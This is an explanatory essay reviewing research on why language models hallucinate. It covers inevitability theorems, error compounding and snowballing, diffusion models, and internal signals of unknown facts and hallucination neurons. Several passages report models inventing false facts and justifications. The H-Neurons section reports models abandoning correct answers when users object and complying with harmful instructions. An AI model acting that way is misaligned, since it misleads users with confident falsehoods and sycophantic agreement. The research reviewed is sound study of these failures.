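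In one study, researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, then tested the models on materials added to a database after the training data ended. The models found more of these materials as that share rose. For gpt-oss-20b, this held even when the number of different combinations stayed the same. In a separate test on unseen materials from the same database release as the training data, gpt-oss-20b's discoveries and hallucinations both increased as the share rose.

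Singletons in the experiment are combinations of elements, whereas in the theorem they are facts. The experiment also counts a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matches the recorded formula, so it may reject valid alternatives. Even so, it suggests that removing singletons to prevent hallucination could also make a model worse at discovery.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

These results concern how often base models make errors under certain conditions. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompt.

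Their proof uses the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models that some procedure can generate one after another, including every stage of their training, and list all possible questions. Then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. A small version with yes-or-no answers looks like this, with the answers that matter in bold:

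| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model gets at least one question wrong. When the answers can be any string of text, Xu and colleagues can choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. The tenth model is then wrong on the tenth question and every later one, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

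The argument is valid, but it chooses the correct answers to contradict the model. For any given model, the theorem guarantees that some possible set of correct answers would prove it wrong. It doesn't show that the correct answers in our world are of this kind. Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, does not depend on what a chatbot says about it. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. People can indeed ask questions that refer to the model itself, such as a request for a sentence it cannot write, but few users need answers to such questions.

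They also count any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination. If the correct output is a date, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, just as a wrong date does. These are very different for a chatbot's users, because "I don't know" doesn't tell them anything false.

Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that was wrong only about texts more than a billion words long would be wrong infinitely often, and no user would notice. A response to Xu and colleagues makes this point in its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

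Mohsin and colleagues support the strong claim with the halting problem, rather than a problem constructed for the proof. The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a language model always answered yes or no and was wrong in only finitely many cases, a program could look up the correct answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases. This limit is real, and programmers do ask whether a loop will end. But the proof requires a yes or no every time. A model that can't solve the problem can still avoid stating a falsehood by saying "I can't tell" about the hard cases.

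A third line of work studies what a model can learn from correct examples alone. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan imagine a learner that sees valid sentences of an unknown language and is never told which sentences are invalid. In general, the learner cannot work out which language it is seeing. Yet, as Das and Srivastava explain, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that it can eventually produce new sentences that are all valid.

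Kalai and colleagues describe this work, together with a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, as showing a trade-off between validity and variety. For many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output, a failure called mode collapse. For an assistant, mode collapse would mean that some true statements never appear in its answers. That is a real loss, but most users would prefer a narrower assistant to one that makes things up, as long as it can still tell them what they need.

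Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, though people often cite their theorem as proof of it. They hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, by which they mean calibrated ones. Their counterexample is a system that answers from a database and a calculator and declines everything else. Kalai and Vempala had also warned in 2023 against concluding from their result that hallucination is inevitable. In OpenAI's companion article, Kalai and colleagues distinguish avoiding hallucination from answering every question correctly. No model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can decline those.

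If the calibrated model that gets about 20% of birthdays wrong is changed to say "I don't know" whenever it would have picked a date at random, its errors disappear. The theorem still holds, because δ has risen to about 0.2 and the lower bound has fallen to zero. Post-training can make this change because it doesn't have to preserve calibration. The theorems therefore set no minimum hallucination rate for a finished assistant, and they don't explain why assistants still invent birthdays after plenty of post-training.

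An assistant can abstain without first solving the Is-It-Valid task, which is impossible for facts it has never seen. The model cannot tell which of 365 dates is a stranger's birthday, but if it gives all of them about the same probability, that is a sign that it does not have the answer.

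## Does predicting the next word explain hallucination?

When a chatbot gives a false answer, people often say that it only predicts the next word. They may mean that training rewards text that sounds right, whether or not it is true. They may mean that small errors pile up as an answer gets longer. Or they may mean that writing one token at a time causes the problem, so a model with a different design would not hallucinate. These are separate arguments, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

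### Plausible text and true text

Pretraining text isn't labeled true or false, so if a true ending and a false ending are equally common in similar texts, training doesn't make the model more likely to produce the true one. This explains the form of many hallucinations well. DeepSeek's made-up thesis had a title, a university and a year because descriptions of real theses usually have them. It may also partly explain why hallucinations sound confident, since people who don't know someone's birthday rarely publish anything saying so.

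However, training a model to predict text also rewards it for learning facts that make the text easier to predict. Suppose a page reads "Albert Einstein was born on 14 March". A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability gets a penalty of 5.9 for the date, while a model that gives 14 March a probability of 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.05. The date appears on many web pages, and learning it lowers the penalty on each of them. Similarly, people who write out a multiplication usually get it right, so a model that can multiply will predict their text better than one that can't.

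The lack of true and false labels can't be the whole problem either. Nobody labels spelling mistakes in the training text, yet large models rarely make them. Kalai and colleagues explain in OpenAI's companion article that spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so these errors disappear as models grow. Labels also wouldn't help a model produce a birthday that isn't in its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern.

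The first argument is therefore correct but incomplete, because it can't be used to predict which facts a model will invent. That depends on how often a fact appears in the training text and whether it can be inferred from a pattern. The argument also fits base models better than assistants, because post-training rewards assistants for more than matching existing text, even though they still write one token at a time.

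### Do errors pile up?

The second argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. His target is autoregressive models, which write each token on the basis of the tokens before it. In a 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

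P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01 and the answer has 100 tokens, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The percentage is much lower for longer answers.

| Chance of error per token (e) | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and cannot be made factual without a major redesign. In an online thread, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he accepted that training can reduce the per-token error rate, e, but not to zero. He wrote that a real solution would need equally fluent models that are not autoregressive. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

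The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it assumes errors are equally likely at every position, are independent of one another, and can never be recovered from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Equal risk is also doubtful, since most of the risk in a short biography lies in the names and dates, and very little in words such as "the" and "was".

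How much recovery matters depends on what "correct" means. If it means the text contains no false statements, a later correction doesn't help, and the formula rightly implies that longer answers are more likely to contain an error. The formula applies to people too. An author who makes a mistake on one page in a hundred has about a 5% chance of writing a 300-page book without any.

If "correct" means that the model ends up with the right answer, recovery from errors changes the result. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a process that can leave the right track and come back. If the chance of leaving is 1% per token and the chance of returning is 5%, the probability of being on track settles at 0.05/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 83%, as the text gets longer. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* similarly argues that a model that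 reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise.

A more basic problem with using the formula to explain hallucination is that it takes e, the chance that each token is wrong, as given. It doesn't explain why that chance is high for Kalai's birthday and tiny for Einstein's. DeepSeek-V3's answer to the birthday question was only a day and a month, so hardly any errors could have accumulated.

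### One mistake leads to another

Errors are not independent. One false statement can make the next more likely, which partly supports LeCun's worry. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes-or-no questions they wrote about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator fits two descriptions, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before showing any reasoning, and then justified that answer.

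GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which actually equals 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Overall, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false justifications as wrong when tested on them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations because they come from staying consistent with an earlier mistake rather than from a lack of knowledge.

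ChatGPT answered only 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 17%. These scores probably exaggerate the problem, since the right answer was "Yes" for every question about a prime and "No" for all the rest. A model that tended to give the wrong one of those two answers would fail a whole set of questions.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut errors to zero on the senator questions, to 10% or less on the prime number questions and to 30% or less on the flight questions. The models were predicting the next token with either prompt, so much of the trouble came from answering before working anything out. Reasoning first did not stop the snowballing, though. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong responses contained a false step that it could recognise as false on its own.

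Lamba and colleagues also list the random choice of tokens among the causes of hallucination. But in the main experiment, the models always chose the most likely token, so randomness did not cause their errors. Adding randomness left the error rates about the same.

These are old models, but Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in the long answers of newer open models. In the Qwen3 family, a claim that followed an unsupported claim was more likely to be unsupported. The increase was 8% for the smallest model and 71% for one with 8 billion parameters. Differences in difficulty between subjects could produce this pattern on their own, but it also held among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

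Chakrabarti's own estimates suggest that bigger models are more reliable for most users, although he argues the opposite from such results. On one set of prompts, the share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to about 28% for the largest. The largest model's share grew faster in relative terms but stayed far lower throughout. Most of its claims were still supported at the end of an answer, so an early error did not make everything after it wrong.

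Chakrabarti also tried to stop one false claim from leading to another. He had a stronger model follow the smaller one as it wrote, and made tokens less likely when the two models' disagreement about them was far from its average. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. When he applied it only between one false claim and the next, it prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. Some of the benefit may come from the stronger model's knowledge, although he kept the average disagreement between the two models fixed to guard against this.

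### Can models correct themselves?

LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent would be reasonable if models never retracted anything. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They collected wrong answers that each model could recognise as wrong, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, and let the model continue writing after each one. The models retracted at most 26% of these answers, and on one set of questions a model retracted only 1.5%.

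Yang and Jia were able to change the low retraction rate by altering the models' internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that separates answers the models treat as right from answers they treat as wrong. When they pushed the activity towards "wrong" at the last token of an answer, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers. When they pushed it towards "right", retractions almost vanished. The models wrote left to right in every case, so writing left to right cannot be what prevents a retraction.

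Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because these models already retract often, with phrases like "Wait, no, that's not right". It is less clear whether they make fewer false statements in the end. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones, and one whose researchers concluded that they tend to amplify errors in their reasoning instead of correcting them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the question as disputed and the answer as dependent on training. In one study it cites, training on worked examples combined with reinforcement learning on checkable answers could reduce hallucination, while either method alone tended to increase it.

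Many of these comparisons use models that differ in more than how they reason. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a study showing, under matched conditions, that a change which improved reasoning also made a model less factual, and found none. This is a good reason to doubt that long chains of thought make models less factual in general, though it doesn't show that reasoning is harmless.

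Reasoning models still make the kind of mistake that Zhang and colleagues found in 2023. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that they often get a step wrong in the middle of a chain of reasoning but answer correctly when asked about that step alone.

In another experiment, *PHRBench* (2026) added false statements to the prompts for 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower than when the added statements were true. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 62% to 45%. Most models usually accepted the false statement or worked around it. GPT-5.2 openly corrected it in 4% of responses, compared with 39% for the largest Qwen3 model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correction rate rose from 8% to 26% as model size increased.

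These results are a poor guide to how models treat their own errors, because the false statement came from the prompt and a model may reasonably go along with what a user tells it. Most responses were also short, so the models had little room to reconsider. But the range from 4% to 39% is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on recovery that all autoregressive models share.

### Is writing one token at a time the flaw?

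The third argument is that a model which picks one token after another cannot plan what it will say, and so talks itself into falsehoods. A basic rule of probability, the chain rule, shows that the format imposes no such limit. The probability of any text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

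Any set of probabilities over whole texts can be split exactly into probabilities for each next token, including a set that never produces a falsehood. Suppose an ideal model, asked in which month a stranger was born, should reply "I don't know" 90% of the time, "In June" 6% of the time and "In July" 4% of the time. Its first token is "I" with probability 0.9 and "In" with probability 0.1. After "In", it writes "June" with probability 0.6 and "July" with probability 0.4. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.6 gives the required 6% for "In June".

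Kalai and colleagues use this to answer the objection that a model can start a sentence it has no accurate way to finish. After "Adam Kalai was born on", a model that doesn't know the date has few good ways to continue. But the probability of writing that opening is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it. A model that assigns little probability to statements about Kalai's birthday will therefore rarely begin one unprompted. They write that, statistically, producing one word at a time matters no more for a model than for a human speaker. Their proof that base models make errors does not assume next-word prediction, so it would apply equally to a model that produced whole documents at once.

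The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a model can compute them in time. To begin its reply to "Is 9677 prime?" with a correct yes or no, a model has to work out the answer before it writes anything. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, if some widely held conjectures are true, a transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot test large numbers for primality in a single step. It can spread the work over many steps if it reasons before answering. So the order of writing does matter when a model answers before it calculates. Reasoning for longer will not, however, recover a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

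### Models that do not write left to right

Diffusion language models offer a direct test of whether next-word prediction explains hallucination, because they are the kind of non-autoregressive model that LeCun asked for. They start with a block of random or blank tokens and refine all the positions together over several rounds. In a simplified example, a two-word text changes from "blue moon" to "dark cloud" to "red sunset". Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that produces 256 tokens at a time in an average of about 12 rounds.

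The method is much faster than writing one token at a time, but when the model updates several positions in the same round, it chooses each new token independently of the others, so they may not fit together. DiffusionGemma has ways to reduce this problem, though Google DeepMind says converting the model to diffusion made it perform somewhat worse than the autoregressive model it came from.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared how often diffusion and autoregressive models hallucinate. It paired LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, with Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model of similar architecture and size. It also paired Dream-7B, another diffusion model, with Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model its developers started from, so those two models should know much the same facts. All four were base models. The tests, adapted from *HalluLens*, asked for short facts, for long answers on subjects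 in Wikipedia, and for descriptions of species and medicines with invented names.

| Model | Design | Wrong, as a share of attempted short answers | Supported claims in long answers | Invented names treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 40.8% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 27.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 37.6% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 34.5% | 98.5% |

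The diffusion model did worse on all of these measures than the left-to-right model it was paired with. If generating text from left to right were the main cause of hallucination, we would expect the diffusion model to do better.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of next-word prediction. LLaDA and Llama 3 were trained on different data, and converting Qwen into Dream changed its parameters and may have damaged some of its knowledge. In the tests, the models also refined blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, which is longer than the blocks they were trained on.

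Another objection is that these diffusion models can't change a token once they have settled on it, even if later tokens make it implausible. Guo and Tan think that early errors therefore become entrenched, much as they do in snowballing. A diffusion model that could edit its earlier text might do better. Several groups have proposed ways to allow this, but Guo and Tan did not test them.

Some evidence suggests that a freer order helps. Dream fills in tokens in a flexible order, and its long answers improved as Guo and Tan raised the number of rounds from 128 to 1,024. LLaDA, which in practice works mostly from left to right, hardly improved. But Dream's flexible order also meant that it sometimes placed an unrelated number or programming word far ahead in the text, then wrote towards it and abandoned the question. People labeled a set of Dream's hallucinated outputs by type of failure, and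 58% showed this problem.

After instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, the results were mixed. The diffusion model LLaDA2.0-mini treated only 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for the autoregressive model it came from. But nearly half of its refusals contained the same phrase, "As of now, there is no...", which suggests that it may simply have learned a habit of refusing. Dream's tuned version had 95% of its claims supported in long answers, but it typically made only two claims per answer, while Qwen's made 54. In both cases, training on when to make a claim seems to have affected the numbers at least as much as the order in which the model generates words.

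Guo and Tan's main results cover small models, and diffusion models have since advanced. Inception, a company that sells diffusion models, says in *Diffusion at Scale* that its Mercury 3 is more than 40 times larger than its first model and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. But general benchmarks don't show how often a model makes things up. Researchers are now building hallucination detectors specifically for diffusion models, and *TRE* (2026), which presents one, treats hallucination as a practical problem for these models too. Better diffusion models may yet hallucinate less than autoregressive ones, but existing ones already show that a model can hallucinate without writing left to right.

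### "Always hallucinating"

Some people conclude that a language model is always hallucinating and that some of its hallucinations happen to be true. They are right that a model has no separate procedure for making things up. It produces Einstein's birthday and a stranger's birthday in the same way.

The claim that models just predict the next word applies to true and false answers alike, so it can't explain the difference between them. The suggestion that true answers are lucky also conflicts with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends heavily on how many training documents cover a fact.

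The slogan that language models are always hallucinating also can't explain why similar models give false answers at such different rates. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and the later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%, so they knew about the same amount. But o4-mini gave false answers to 75% of the questions, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model declined to answer 52% of the questions, while o4-mini declined 1%.

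## Can a model tell that it does not know?

The SimpleQA results suggest that a model can have some internal signal of when it does not know an answer. The data and next-word explanations often assume that it has none, so it fills gaps left by the training text with something plausible. Without such a signal, a model that declined some questions would lose right answers along with wrong ones. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had known as much as o4-mini but declined questions at random, it would have got only about half as many right. It got nearly as many right, so it seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

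### What models report about their own knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer an open question, then asked it whether its answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "True". Larger models judged their answers more accurately, and their judgments improved further when they first saw several of their own answers to the same question.

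They also trained an extra output to predict whether the model would get a question right, before the model wrote anything. After training on trivia, this output partly predicted which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions the model would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

A model could learn to predict whether it will answer correctly without any self-knowledge, by learning which questions are generally hard. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own results than each other's. This suggests some self-knowledge, although general difficulty may explain most of their success at prediction.

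Most of these were base models, and later training can change the result. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that pretraining should often calibrate a model over the meanings of its answers, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" count as one answer. The theory gives no reason to expect this calibration after reinforcement learning. It also doesn't predict calibration when a model reasons at length before answering, because at the first token the model may have no good estimate of which answer it will reach.

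The confidence that a chatbot states in words can be much less informative than its internal probabilities. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of a model's probability over possible tokens is a much better guide to whether its answer is right. So these small models contain information about their likely errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

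Some larger models state their confidence far more accurately. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored each answer with

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so lower is better. A model that picks at random among four options and always states 25% would average 0.1875.

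Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

A quarter of the questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Models tended to state 25% confidence on these. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them, but it was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact wording of books. Recognising that nobody could answer a question is probably easier than recognising that one's own memory of a book is unreliable.

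Right answers also improve the score, so it doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. Every prompt also asked for a probability, and a model that states 25% when asked might still name a colour without any warning in ordinary use.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers some questions and declines others. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then changed those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

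When Haiku continued text as a base model does, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it replied that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The human-assistant conversation format activates these features whatever the question, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.

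A name like Michael Jordan instead activates features related to Jordan, which activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model can reply "Basketball".

If this account is right, activating the "known answer" features should make the model invent a sport for Batkin. When the researchers did this, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of naming a sport.

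The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers.

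This may partly explain why models invent references, since a researcher's name can be familiar even if the model can't recall any of their papers. Adam Kalai may be a similar case, as his papers are widely available but his birthday is not. A similar mechanism could explain the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 invented for him, although Lindsey and colleagues studied only Claude.

Some of their results fit the account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes, so we can't tell from this work what share of hallucinations begins with a half-known name.

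### A signal that exists before post-training

An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

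They then looked for directions in the models' internal activity that separated the two groups. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, one direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same directions separated the groups for all four kinds of subject.

Pushing the activity of that model's chat version in the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly every question about unknown subjects. Removing that direction greatly reduced refusals. Pushing in the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it made the model invent details about a fictional player, Wilson Brown. These pushes were about twice as large as the model's normal activity, and the effects were weaker in the larger models.

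The "unknown" direction can interfere with recall as well as make the model more likely to decline to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues pushed the model in this direction, certain parts that normally fetch facts about a name by attending to it attended to it less.

The directions came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced. This is strong evidence against the idea that a base model invents facts because it has no internal signal that it does not know the answer. The signal exists, but pretraining does little to train the model to respond to it by declining.

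Even the chat model used the signal poorly. When the researchers asked it whether it was sure it knew an unknown person, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes". They also found a direction related to uncertainty that partly separated right answers from wrong ones in another Gemma model, with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

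### Are there hallucination neurons?

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons (the basic computing units of a model) that predict hallucination. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, never declining to answer. They measured how much each neuron contributed as the model wrote its answer, then trained a classifier to tell false answers from true ones using as few neurons as possible.

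Classifiers could predict errors using fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. On new trivia questions, they were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, accuracy was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, which again suggests that the signal forms during pretraining.

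Gao and colleagues then turned the neurons' activity up and down. Turning it up generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and to give up a right answer when a user objected. The models also followed harmful instructions more often. The researchers conclude that these neurons encode a tendency to comply, and that a model invents an answer partly because the user has asked for one. This is plausible, but their four tests measured compliance, not how often models invent answers to ordinary factual questions.

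A later study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), did test ordinary questions and found only a small effect. It used a similar method on two models with 4 billion parameters each, and the neurons it found again predicted errors. But switching off nine of these neurons in Gemma 3 lowered its accuracy on trivia only from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so much of the fall was not specific to the chosen neurons. The study also graded refusals as wrong, so we can't tell from the drop whether the model made more or fewer false statements.

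The name "hallucination neurons" is also misleading. Cavus and colleagues used a classifier to pick out 22 of these neurons in Gemma 3 across three sets of questions. None was picked for all three sets, and 19 were closely correlated with neurons the classifier had not picked. The signal is apparently spread across many more neurons than the few it selected.

This signal may not carry over to new subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five small models. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.56 on the others, slightly better than guessing. However, in some tasks the model had to judge whether financial news was positive or whether an act was moral. A wrong answer there doesn't mean the model lacks a fact, so there is little reason to expect the same signal. Cavus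 and colleagues got better results between factual subjects, where a classifier trained on trivia reached 0.87 on biomedical questions. Developers building detectors from such signals would still have to test them on each new subject.

### Familiar but false

A signal that a model is recalling something does not show that what it recalls is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), two open models completed 12,293 factual statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much each model's prediction changed.

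They called a false answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. An example is giving Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that often appears in text about him, when he was born in Honolulu. They called the remaining errors unassociated, such as giving Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, someone the model knows nothing about.

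In Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, but managed only 0.48–0.69 for associated hallucinations. The internal activity behind "Chicago" resembled that behind a correct answer because in both cases the model was using something it had learned about Obama. When trained to decline, the model learned to do so for 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

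Most errors in this test were the kind that is easier to detect. Associated hallucinations, the harder kind, made up only 16% of Llama's errors, but about 29% for the most popular subjects. Users often ask about popular subjects, so a detector that mainly measures familiarity could miss many of the errors they see. The percentages depend on where Cheang and colleagues drew the line between the two kinds.

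### Facts that models know but fail to use

Models also make errors when they seem to have all the facts they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this inference misalignment. Their test, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

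In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each scientist had won the prize. They did the same for the deciding fact in each of the other questions, to see whether a model that chose wrongly could still state the facts correctly.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model got both separate facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 78% |
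| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |

Gemini helped write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate. More reasoning greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek, much as it did on the prime number and senator questions from 2023. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the scientists when given the facts, but often failed when they had to recall them during the comparison.

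However, the separate questions are a weak test of knowledge because they are yes-or-no questions, and a model that guessed would get both right about a quarter of the time. The true share of errors made despite knowing the facts is therefore probably lower than the figure in the table.

TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions whose prompts contain the decisive information. One asks whether to tow a trailer to its brake test or walk there without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, and missing facts can hardly explain these mistakes.

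Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association in the training text can overpower the detail that decides the question. In simplified form, their theorem says that

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (f_wrong / f_right) × (c_wrong / c_right)

Here f is how often the association behind each answer occurs in the training text, and c is how strongly that association leads to the answer. If the wrong association is more common and at least as strong, the model will favour the wrong answer.

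The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions, including that the prompt leaves the relative plausibility of the two candidates unchanged, even though the prompt contains the detail that rules one of them out. Hu and colleagues defend this assumption as a special case for candidates that rarely appear together in the training text, and accept that stronger evidence in a prompt can overcome the association. They didn't measure how common the associations were in the models' training data.

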